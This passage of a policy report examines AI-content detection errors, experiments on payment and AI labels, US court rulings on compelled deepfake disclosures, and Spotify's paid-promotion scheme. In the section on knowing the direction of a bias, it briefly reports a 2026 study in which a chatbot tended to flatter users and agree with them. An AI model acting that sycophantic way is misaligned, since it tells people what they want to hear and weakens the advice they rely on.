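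The risk also grows with the number of songs. If errors are independent, a human musician who uploads a 12-song album has a 6 percent chance of at least one false flag, and one with a 200-song catalogue has a 63 percent chance. Errors may not be independent, since a detector that misclassifies one heavily processed voice may flag everything that singer records. Fewer musicians would then face accusations, but each of them would face many.

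The platform can reduce false accusations by flagging only items with very high scores. Suppose a stricter setting catches 90 percent of AI-made items and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of human ones. In the 1 percent case, it would flag 90 AI-made items and about 5 human ones, so roughly one flag in 19 would be wrong instead of one in three. But it would also miss ten AI-made items instead of one.

A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but two detectors trained on similar music may well misclassify the same songs. Original recording files are better evidence, because a singer can supply the unedited takes. A platform that flags 150 songs can ask for those files before it withholds anyone's royalties.

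## What disclosure does to audiences

Payment disclosure and AI labels both rest on the assumption that people judge content differently once they know who paid for it or how it was made. Researchers have tested this for advertising, expert advice and, more recently, AI-generated content. In most of these experiments, everyone sees the same material and a randomly chosen group also sees a disclosure, so a clear difference between the groups must come from the disclosure.

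### Recognising a paid message

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers, with 278,791 participants in total, on product placements, sponsored blog posts, advertorials and similar material. It expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means that disclosure made no difference.

The correlation between seeing a disclosure and recognising the material as advertising was 0.255. If half of an audience sees a disclosure and half of the whole audience recognises the advertising, that correlation means 63 percent of the people who see the disclosure recognise the advertising, compared with 37 percent of the others. Disclosure helps, but many people who see it still miss the advertising, and many others recognise the advertising unaided.

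Opinions changed less. The correlation was −0.132 for credibility and −0.108 for attitude towards the brand. By the same conversion, 45 percent of people who saw a disclosure would like the brand, against 55 percent of those who didn't. For intentions such as buying the product, the correlation was only −0.023, which could easily be chance. So people think slightly less of a brand when they learn it paid for a mention, but seem about as willing to buy it.

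Recognising an advertisement mainly improved people's memory of the brand, while understanding that someone was trying to persuade them lowered their opinion of it. Disclosures that named the brand also made people more likely to recall it. An announcement that Acme Records paid for a song's airplay might therefore partly advertise Acme.

Timing mattered too. Disclosures that came after the content had a correlation of −0.423 with credibility, compared with −0.014 for the rest. People may resent learning that they have just watched an advertisement more than being warned beforehand.

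A disclosure can't do much if nobody notices it. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and found that awareness of disclosures was "rather low", although disclosures worked when noticed. They recommend showing a disclosure for at least three seconds and adding text to any logo. The FCC's four-second minimum for televised candidate advertisements meets the first recommendation.

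The effect of a disclosure also depends on who is speaking. *This Post Is Sponsored* (Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa, 2017) tested Facebook posts from a brand and from a celebrity, with and without the word "Sponsored". The label made people think of the post as persuasion only when the post came from the celebrity. That makes sense, because people already know why a brand praises its own product. A disc jockey is more like the celebrity, since listeners may take his choice of record as a sincere opinion.

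A paid song differs from most of the material in these studies because listeners can decide for themselves whether they like it, while someone reading a sponsored review of a vacuum cleaner has to rely on the reviewer. Disclosure may therefore affect a listener's opinion of the song less than their belief that it is popular.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change what the person with the conflict of interest does. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with advice from others. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. The advisors could examine each jar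 closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

In one group, the advisors also earned more when the estimates were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimates were too high, and only one group's estimators were told of this conflict. The six jars held an average of $18.16. The advisors suggested an average of $16.48 with no conflict, $20.16 with an undisclosed conflict and $24.16 with a disclosed one. Disclosing the conflict therefore raised the average suggestion by $4.00, slightly more than the $3.68 that the conflict itself added.

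The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the advisors' extra exaggeration. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that the estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, while their advisors earned more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) describe further studies in which disclosure backfired, including one on estimating house prices, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

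The researchers offer two explanations for the advisors' behaviour. Some may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. Others may feel less obliged to someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. The evidence for licensing is stronger. In a follow-up study, participants thought misleading someone was less unethical after a disclosure. The evidence on exaggeration was mixed, because some advisors toned down their advice after disclosure for fear people would ignore it.

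Warnings also do little to help people ignore a number. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers were still biased towards the figure, and the warnings had no significant effect.

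Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. In another experiment, participants chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisors stood to gain if participants chose the worse one. Among the participants who received bad advice, 52 percent followed it when the advisor did not disclose the conflict, and 81 percent did when the advisor disclosed it. Participants who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable implying that the advisor was dishonest.

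This last effect probably doesn't apply to radio. A listener can change the station without offending the disc jockey, and in the lottery experiments the pressure fell when people could choose in private. Moral licensing is more plausible. A programme director who has announced that a label paid for a record may feel free to play it more often than he otherwise would.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisors have reputations to protect or when the people they advise can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. An advisor who says that a jar worth at most $30 contains $40 is plainly lying, but a doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe in it. Similarly, nobody can prove that a disc jockey doesn't like the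 record he was paid to play.

### Belief in AI-generated pictures

Many experiments on AI labels use pictures, because a realistic picture can serve as evidence that something happened. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The larger drop is modest, and would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th.

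In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. People may share a picture they know is fake because it is funny.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a similar drop among 877 German Instagram users. They saw twelve posts, half with real photographs and half with AI images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Labels reduced belief that the events had happened by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. *From AI labels to trust* reports that labels on AI videos also made the videos seem less authentic, but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share.

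These effects may be smaller outside experiments. The researchers showed people the posts and asked about them, but someone scrolling through a feed may never read the label.

### True claims and unlabelled fakes

An AI label describes how a picture was made, but readers may take it to mean that the story is false. Suppose a newspaper illustrates an accurate report about a flood with an AI-generated picture and labels it correctly. Some readers may conclude from the label that the flood didn't happen.

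In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels reduced people's belief in political news posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. A study of more than 400 participants, described by The Debrief, found that labels on science posts reduced trust in correct information and made misinformation more credible. The second result is hard to explain, though some readers may see machines as impartial.

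Labels can also affect the items that don't have them. When platforms label only some AI content, people may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. In the German experiment, only three of the six AI images had labels. Participants in the labelled groups found the unlabelled images slightly more authentic than the control group did, by about a fifth of the direct effect, or roughly 0.05 standard deviations. The same pattern appeared in the experiments with 11,044 people. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that labels on AI images also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Those photographs were correctly unlabelled, so labelling every AI image wouldn't prevent this.

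In a rough calculation from the German figures, labelling a share s of AI fakes changes average belief in all fakes by −0.27s + 0.054(1 − s). This is zero when s is one in six, and below that the added trust in unlabelled fakes outweighs the reduced trust in labelled ones. Instagram labelled only 14 percent of the AI posts in Indicator's test in March 2026. But the calculation assumes the spillover stays the same size however rare labels are, and people who seldom see a label probably draw weaker conclusions from its absence.

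Telling people that the labelling is incomplete may not stop them from placing extra trust in unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier study of misinformation warnings in which this extra trust persisted even after researchers had explained the labelling policy.

### Persuasive arguments

A picture loses its value as evidence if AI generated it, but an argument can be good whoever wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had generated the message, some that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about its author.

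The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Adding an AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about two points. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Inattention or disbelief doesn't explain these results, since 92 percent of the people who saw a label believed it.

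The word "expert" may have helped the AI message, and the researchers collected the data in 2024, when people knew less about AI. They had also corrected the factual errors in the messages. A plain "AI-generated" label on a weaker argument might have had a larger effect. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a study in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset the effect.

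*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults. AI labels made texts seem less accurate and less interesting, but didn't reduce support for the policies the texts argued for. Readers can apparently trust a text less and still be persuaded by it, so researchers who measure only credibility may overestimate how well labels protect people from propaganda.

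### Liking art and recognising AI music

People also seem to like the same work less when they believe that AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled "AI-generated" rather than "human-created". *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tend to credit the works they like to humans, whatever their true source. They may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they like it, and that study's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

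Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, faced the same difficulty with news. They showed 2,870 British adults an article with either a real photograph or a similar AI image. Changing the image or adding a label hardly affected how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But demand was about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the image was AI-generated, even when it was a real photograph. These readers may have rejected the newsletter because of the image, or suspected the image because they already disliked the outlet.

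The main evidence for music is a survey that the streaming service Deezer (2025) paid the polling company Ipsos to conduct. In October 2025, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in eight countries to listen to three tracks and decide whether each was entirely AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97 percent failed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), two of the tracks were AI-generated rock and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

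Deezer doesn't explain the scoring, but the 97 percent is presumably the share of participants who got at least one of the three tracks wrong, not the share of tracks misjudged. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5 percent of the time. The participants did worse than that, so something about these tracks may have misled them. Three rock excerpts are too few to show how well people recognise AI music in general.

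In the same survey, 80 percent of respondents wanted clear labels on entirely AI-generated music. Among those who use streaming services, 40 percent said they would skip such a track without listening, but 66 percent said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. Their behavior may be quite different. Deezer also had an interest in these answers, because it was the only streaming service labelling such music at the time and had applied for patents on its detection technology.

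### A motive or a method

A payment label gives the audience a reason to doubt the speaker and a clue about which way the speaker is biased. If a carmaker paid for a review, the reviewer probably praised the car too much. An AI-written review may be too kind, too harsh or fair, so readers who see an AI label have to guess whether and how to correct for bias.

This helps explain why AI labels have such varied effects. A label on a picture that supposedly records an event removes the picture's value as evidence, while a label on an argument leaves the reasoning intact. A label on a painting or song mainly affects people who care whether a human made it. Payment labels have more consistent effects on opinion because the audience can draw much the same conclusion from all of them.

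Knowing the direction of a bias isn't always enough to correct for it, however. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A basic label saying it was AI made no measurable difference, perhaps because people already knew. Warnings about its flattery made it seem less objective but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. Similarly, the students in the coin experiment knew which way their advisors were biased but still discounted the advice too little.

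### Deterring the sender

Disclosure can protect an audience even if nobody responds to it, by discouraging senders from doing something they would have to disclose. Experiments that only compare labelled and unlabelled content can't detect this deterrent effect, because the researchers have already chosen the content.

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) measured deterrence directly. Advisors knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while advisees saw only a small corner of it and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 dots of the truth. In the first experiment, every advisor earned more if the advisee's estimate was too high. In the second, advisors could choose between that arrangement and payment for accuracy.

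| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict unavoidable: average exaggeration | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Conflict unavoidable: accurate estimates | 27.5% | 13% |
| Conflict avoidable: average exaggeration | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Conflict avoidable: accurate estimates | 14% | 35% |

When advisors couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure made their advice worse, as in the coin experiment. When they could avoid it, 33 percent of those who had to disclose the conflict accepted it, compared with 63 percent of those who didn't have to. In a third experiment with 248 advisors, the rates were 16 and 39 percent.

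Payola resembles the avoidable conflict because a disc jockey can refuse $50. But the advisors in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments couldn't take the money and hide it, as many disc jockeys and stations did after 1960. The experiments therefore show what disclosure might achieve if everyone obeyed the rule.

Some laws make drug companies' payments to doctors public, and the evidence on their effects is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug. The federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. Another study found that in states with public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more, perhaps because publicity embarrasses doctors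 into refusing small gifts but not consulting contracts.

Deterrence is also less clearly a benefit for AI labels. A payola rule that stops record companies from paying disc jockeys has arguably done its job. An AI rule might instead discourage an illustrator from using a harmless tool, or lead her to use it without disclosing it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that labelled content can attract less engagement, which gives people a reason not to disclose. The German experiment suggests another reason, since an unlabelled fake gained some credibility from the labels on other posts.

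## Legal limits on compelled disclosure

A disclosure law can fail in court even if its labels would help audiences. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the right not to speak, so the government must justify requiring anyone to add a label. Payola law has been justified on the grounds that broadcasters use publicly owned airwaves, but most people who publish AI-generated content use no comparable public resource.

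### Cheap postage and scarce airwaves

The 1912 requirement to label advertising survived because it was a condition of subsidised postage. Two New York newspaper publishers sued to block it, arguing that Congress was using the post office "to regulate journalism". In *Lewis Publishing v. Morgan* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court replied that Congress had only set the terms of a privilege. By the government's figures, the post office lost $70 million a year on newspapers and magazines and earned as much on letters, for which it charged eighty times the rate. A Senate committee had reasoned that readers who helped pay for delivery deserved to know who controlled these publications.

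Kielbowicz and Lawson note that a publisher who refused to comply could still use the mail at the ordinary rates. The justices stressed that they were not considering a general regulation of newspapers. They also declined to endorse the government's broader claim that Congress could exclude anything it liked from the mail. *Lewis* therefore supports requiring a label as a condition of a public benefit, but offers little guidance on requiring one from everyone who publishes.

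For broadcasters, the benefit was a licence. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a rule giving people attacked on the air a chance to reply. It reasoned that the government could require more of broadcasters than of newspapers because more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. Even under this scarcity rationale, the government has to show that a rule on broadcast content is narrowly tailored to a substantial interest.

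The scarcity rationale has weakened since then. *Comments of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2024), filed by a free-speech organisation that opposes most such rules, collects the evidence. The FCC concluded in 1985 that scarcity no longer justified regulating content. In 1994 the Supreme Court refused to extend the rationale to cable, and in 2000 an appeals court ordered the FCC to repeal the rule that *Red Lion* had upheld. None of this overruled *Red Lion*, which still helps the FCC defend rules for radio and television stations. But it doesn't help defend AI labels on websites or streaming services, which don't need a broadcast licence.

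### Three labels and two tests

When neither spectrum scarcity nor a subsidy justifies a compelled label, courts usually apply one of two tests. Few laws pass the harder test, strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

The easier test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. Under this test, the government can require a factual, uncontroversial statement in commercial advertising if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A label can fail this test because of its size. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked San Francisco's health warning on sugary-drink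 advertisements because it would have covered 20 percent of each advertisement.

A song is art, but as Coase pointed out, paying a station to play it is a way of advertising the record. If a court agreed, it would probably apply *Zauderer* to a required announcement such as "Acme Records paid for this song". The announcement should pass because it is true, undisputed, and about three seconds long. The result is less certain under strict scrutiny, because a notice on the station's website would be less restrictive, although hardly any listeners would see it. The payola rule for records could therefore probably survive without *Red Lion*.

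The rule for free political films depends more on spectrum scarcity because those films aren't commercial advertising. But courts apply an intermediate test, exacting scrutiny, to disclosures about campaign money. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld a requirement that political advertisements state who was responsible for them. Payment disclosure therefore has legal support even in politics, where speech gets the most protection.

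Suppose a shampoo advertisement shows an AI-generated woman praising her softer hair, and the law requires the words "AI-generated person". This is commercial speech, the required statement is factual, and it stops viewers from mistaking her for a real customer. The requirement would probably pass *Zauderer* if the label were small. It would be harder to defend if AI had generated only the bathroom tiles behind a real customer, since viewers wouldn't be deceived about anything that matters. An advertiser could also argue that an AI label is controversial because audiences treat it as a warning. The experiments in which labels reduced belief in true claims would support that argument. Both requirements would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny, since the state could enforce its existing laws against false advertising instead.

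Suppose a state requires a comedian to label a satirical clip in which a senator's cloned voice confesses to hating voters. *Zauderer* doesn't apply to political satire, so the requirement must satisfy strict scrutiny. The state would have to show that no less restrictive measure, such as publicly stating that the confession was fake, would protect voters.

### A duty to ask

A regulator also needs authority from Congress, and courts have read the FCC's authority over sponsorship narrowly. The FCC's 2021 rule on foreign sponsors required stations to question anyone who leased airtime, and the questions had to cover sponsors further back in the production chain.

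Stations then had to check the answers by looking up the lessee on the Justice Department's website of registered foreign agents and in the FCC's reports on foreign media outlets. The FCC compared this to the credit check a sensible business runs on a new customer.

The National Association of Broadcasters and two other groups challenged only the look-up, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *NAB v. FCC* in July 2022. The duty of reasonable diligence covers only a station's employees and the people "with whom it deals directly", so it does not extend to checking a government website. According to the FCC's *Sponsorship Identification Requirements for Foreign Government-Provided Programming* (2024), the court read this as a duty to inquire, not to investigate. The FCC pointed to its general power to make rules under section 317, but the court held that this power was for filling gaps and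 that Congress had left none here.

The same court had taken a similar view in *Loveday* in 1983. Stations had heard undocumented accusations and denials about who was behind a political advertisement. The court declined to make the stations decide who was right, partly for constitutional reasons.

Notice & Comment argues that the 2022 decision ignored why Congress wrote the clause. In 1960 Congress was worried about disc jockeys taking money, and it makes sense to ask a disc jockey because he knows whether he took $50. A front for a foreign government exists to hide the connection, so asking it is nearly useless. This is a good argument about what would work, but it is weaker as a reading of the statute, because the clause isn't limited to music and a company that leases airtime is plainly someone the station deals with directly.

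The FCC can't make a station search the same two government sites itself, but its replacement rule requires the station to ask the lessee for either a certification or screenshots. The screenshots, an idea that came up during oral argument in the case, show the lessee's searches for its own name on those sites. If the lessee never replies, the station can still air the programme, although it may later have to show that it tried to get an answer. The FCC doesn't hold the station responsible if the lessee's answers are false.

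The decision interprets a statute, so Congress could reverse it by adding a few words to section 317. Until then, the FCC would probably have trouble using that section to require stations to run an AI detector on the advertisements they receive or check them for watermarks.

### The FCC's proposal for political advertisements

In August 2024, the FCC published a proposal to extend broadcast disclosure to AI. Stations would have had to ask whether a political advertisement contained AI-generated content. If it did, they would have had to announce that "the following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". They would also have had to record the answer in the political files they keep for public inspection. The proposal covered both candidate and issue advertisements, but didn't ban any use of AI.

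The FCC cited section 317, its general power to regulate in the public interest, and the provisions that give candidates access to the airwaves. FIRE replied that none of these gave the FCC enough authority. Section 317 applies to paid political advertisements, but it entitles viewers only to the sponsor's name.

The provisions on candidates may even weigh against requiring an AI notice, because they forbid stations to censor candidates' advertisements. The FCC thought a neutral disclaimer wouldn't be censorship, and cited a 1990 case in which it had allowed such disclaimers. FIRE answered that in that case a station using disclaimers had to put them on every candidate's advertisements. An AI notice would appear on only some advertisements and might discredit them. FIRE's argument about section 317 seems the strongest, and *NAB v. FCC* supports it.

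By contrast, the privacy group EPIC argued in its *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) that the FCC had the authority and should go further. It objected that stations would make the same announcement for an AI-generated jingle as for a fabricated speech. A dishonest campaign could exploit this by putting AI-generated music behind a genuine recording of its own candidate saying something embarrassing, because the announcement might lead viewers to doubt the recording.

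EPIC therefore wanted the announcement to specify what was AI-generated, such as a depiction of a candidate. It also wanted stations to ask about watermarks and record what they learned. Finally, it asked the FCC to restrict the most harmful deepfakes, as the agency already restricts hoaxes about crimes and catastrophes.

FIRE also thought the announcement was too broad. A campaign that used AI only to sharpen old footage would have to carry it, and viewers might infer that the campaign was deceiving them. EPIC's more specific wording would address part of this objection, but it would also compel stations to say more.

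Two of the five commissioners dissented. One, Brendan Carr, argued that disclosures in campaign advertising were a matter for the Federal Election Commission. He later became the FCC's chairman. The rule had not taken effect by the 2026 midterms.

### Election deepfakes in court

States had more freedom to legislate than the FCC, but their laws have faced First Amendment challenges. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

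One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, but exempted satire that carried a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He agreed that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire. But he held that the law restricted far too much speech.

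Part of the problem was that the law penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, so a campaign could have faked a video of its candidate rescuing a child. The law also let anyone who received a prohibited video sue, whereas only the person harmed can sue for defamation.

Mendez suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to lies about when and where to vote. He also thought California had not shown that fact-checking would fail, and cited expert evidence that X's Community Notes and its chatbot Grok were already fact-checking at scale. Including Grok seems optimistic, given its mistake about the Sora logo in NewsGuard's test.

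California argued that the label for satire was only a disclosure and should face the more lenient test used for campaign finance disclosures. Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny instead. He wrote that requiring a disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke", and found that the disclaimer would often fill the whole screen.

In January 2026, a judge struck down Hawaii's law on election-related deepfakes for similar reasons, in a case brought by the satirical site The Babylon Bee. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the order at length. The judge found that the state could correct deepfakes or teach voters to spot them. Hawaii's expert agreed that teaching would help but said it would cost more than a ban. The judge also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess whether a video created a "risk" of changing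 votes.

Hawaii let people distribute a deepfake if they added a disclaimer. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Suppose it read "This video has been manipulated by technical means and depicts speech that did not occur", in letters half as wide as they are tall. If the largest caption's letters were a tenth of a widescreen picture's height, the disclaimer would take three lines and cover about 30 percent of the height. If they were a fifth of the height, the disclaimer would need six lines and wouldn't fit. The FCC requires the letters in a sponsor's name to be only 4 percent of the picture's height.

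The most recent ruling concerns a Montana law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements that contain AI-generated content. A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state began investigating. On 16 September 2026 a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer while their lawsuit continues. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. Montana can still enforce the law against other campaigns.

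These decisions make it hard for legislators to decide how much a law should cover. A law limited to harmful deepfakes targets the real problem, but judges see it as favouring praise over criticism. Extending it to every AI-generated picture of a candidate would be more even-handed but would burden far more harmless speech.

A small, neutral label might do better in court than the large disclaimers in California and Hawaii, and higher courts may disagree with these trial judges. But Mendez held that even a law requiring only transparency faces strict scrutiny if the speech isn't commercial, which would make any mandatory AI label on political speech hard to defend. The rulings threaten New York's law on synthetic performers much less, because it applies to commercial advertisements.

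### Federal override of state laws

California's other deepfake statute, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He declined to rule on the free-speech arguments, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. California appealed, and the case was still pending in March 2026, when X's law firm reported filing its brief (Cahill, 2026).

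Section 230 doesn't protect radio or television stations for what they broadcast, which is another reason Congress could make stations responsible for announcing payments. Platforms may also invoke Section 230 against the California rules that take effect in January 2027. Those rules would be easier to defend than AB 2655, because they require platforms to show users the data in a file without requiring them to judge which videos are deceptive.

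Some politicians want to override state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force that would sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify objectionable state laws, including any that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. It told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

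An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration needs Congress, a court, or an agency acting within powers Congress has given it to do that. If the FCC adopted an AI disclosure standard, it would face the objection FIRE raised to its 2024 proposal, that Congress never gave it authority over AI disclosure. The order also didn't prevent New York's labelling law from taking effect in June 2026 or California's in August. Private plaintiffs brought all the successful challenges in California, Hawaii and Montana.

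## Paid promotion in recommendation systems

A radio station plays the same song to all its listeners, while a streaming service uses a recommendation system, software that scores songs and chooses the next one for each listener. In the 1950s, a record label could buy 114 plays a week from the Detroit station WKMH. Buying a set number of plays from a recommendation system is harder, but a label can pay to make its song more likely to be chosen.

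Spotify has sold promotion of this kind since 2020 under the name Discovery Mode. Spotify's *Amplifying Artist Input in Your Personalized Recommendations* described it as an experiment that would give artists "a say in how their music is discovered". The label pays nothing in advance but accepts a lower royalty on some of the song's plays, and in return the software favours the song.

### How Discovery Mode works

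Under Spotify's *Discovery Mode Self-Serve Terms and Conditions*, a label or artist enrols songs a month at a time. Each campaign starts on the 1st, and Spotify accepts entries from the 11th of the previous month. If a song appears both as a single and on an album, Spotify enrols both versions. The campaign ends after a month unless the label has set it to repeat.

Spotify then adds a signal favouring the song to the software that picks music in certain parts of the app. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists these parts as Radio, Autoplay (which keeps the music going when an album or playlist ends) and several kinds of personalised Mix. The signal does not affect playlists that Spotify's editors compile.

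Spotify deducts a fee from the recording royalties on every play of the song in those places. Plays elsewhere earn the full royalty. The terms don't state the fee, but Proton's *What is Spotify Discovery Mode* and LANDR's *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?* put it at 30 percent. Both companies deliver music to streaming services. Proton says the fee reduces income for everyone who shares the royalty, including the artist. An artist may therefore help pay for a campaign that the label chose, much as bands helped pay for independent promotion on the radio.

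Spotify doesn't guarantee that Discovery Mode will bring a song any plays, playlist places or new listeners. It also considers whether people engage with the song, so a label can't rely on Discovery Mode to keep promoting one that listeners skip.

A band with no audience can't use Discovery Mode to find its first listeners, even though the program needs no cash and so should suit the newcomers that Coase thought payola helped. According to Proton, an artist needs at least 25,000 monthly listeners to take part. The song must have been on Spotify for 30 days and already have some plays in the places where the promotion operates.

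### When the deal pays

At an assumed royalty of $5 per thousand plays, a song with 100,000 plays a month in Radio, Autoplay and the Mixes earns $500. The 30 percent fee cuts the royalty to $3.50 per thousand, so the label breaks even only if plays rise by about 43 percent, to 142,857. For any fee f, the required increase is f / (1 − f), which is 0.3 / 0.7 here.

The increase has to be so large because the fee applies to all plays, including the 100,000 the song would have had anyway. If plays rise by only 20 percent, the label earns $420 and has in effect paid $80 for 20,000 extra plays. If Spotify charged the fee only on the extra plays, the label would earn $570.

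The label may recover the loss elsewhere. Someone who discovers the song on Radio may save it and play it later at the full royalty, and 16,000 such plays would make up the $80. Spotify's *Discovery Mode*, a page addressed to artists, reports average increases of 50 percent in saves and 44 percent in additions to users' playlists. These figures come from Spotify's own statistical modelling and measure saves and playlist additions rather than plays, so they don't show whether a typical song breaks even.

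A label's result also depends on how many of its rivals enrol. In the invented example below, ten equally appealing songs compete for the same plays, and each earns $100 a month. A song's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all ten. The example assumes that enrolling doubles a song's weight, because Spotify doesn't publish the real effect.

| Songs enrolled | Income of each enrolled song | Income of each other song | Total royalties |
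|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $100 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $127 | $91 | $945 |
| 4 | $100 | $71 | $829 |
| 9 | $74 | $53 | $716 |
| 10 | $70 | – | $700 |

The first label to enrol gains $27. Once four have enrolled, those four earn only what they earned before Discovery Mode existed. The others still gain by joining, and the last one raises its income from $53 to $70. With all ten enrolled, every song gets as many plays as it did at the start, but Spotify keeps 30 percent of the royalties. When many songs compete, enrolling increases a label's income if it raises the song's weight by more than 43 percent, whatever the other labels do.

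Before radio, sheet-music publishers in a similar position tried to agree to stop paying for promotion. Such an agreement would be much harder for the thousands of labels and artists on Spotify to reach.

*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) studies the same incentives in a formal economic model, in which a streaming service carries music from two labels and one charges a lower royalty. Listeners can choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the service choose. The service saves money by steering them towards the cheaper music, but if it steers them too much, they enjoy the service less and won't pay as much for it.

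In the simplest version of the model, the service steers listeners only if the gap between the two royalties exceeds a threshold that reflects how much listeners mind being steered. If the royalties are $4 and $3 per thousand plays and the threshold is $1.50, the $1 gap is too small, so the service recommends what listeners like best. If the cheaper label then offers a 30 percent discount, its royalty drops to $2.10 and the gap grows to $1.90, which makes steering worthwhile.

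In the model's other case, the service already favours the cheaper label, which may see no reason to discount plays it would get anyway. But if the discount is large enough, the more expensive label could use it to shift recommendations in its own favour. To prevent this, the cheaper label enrols in the discount scheme, and it can end up worse off than before.

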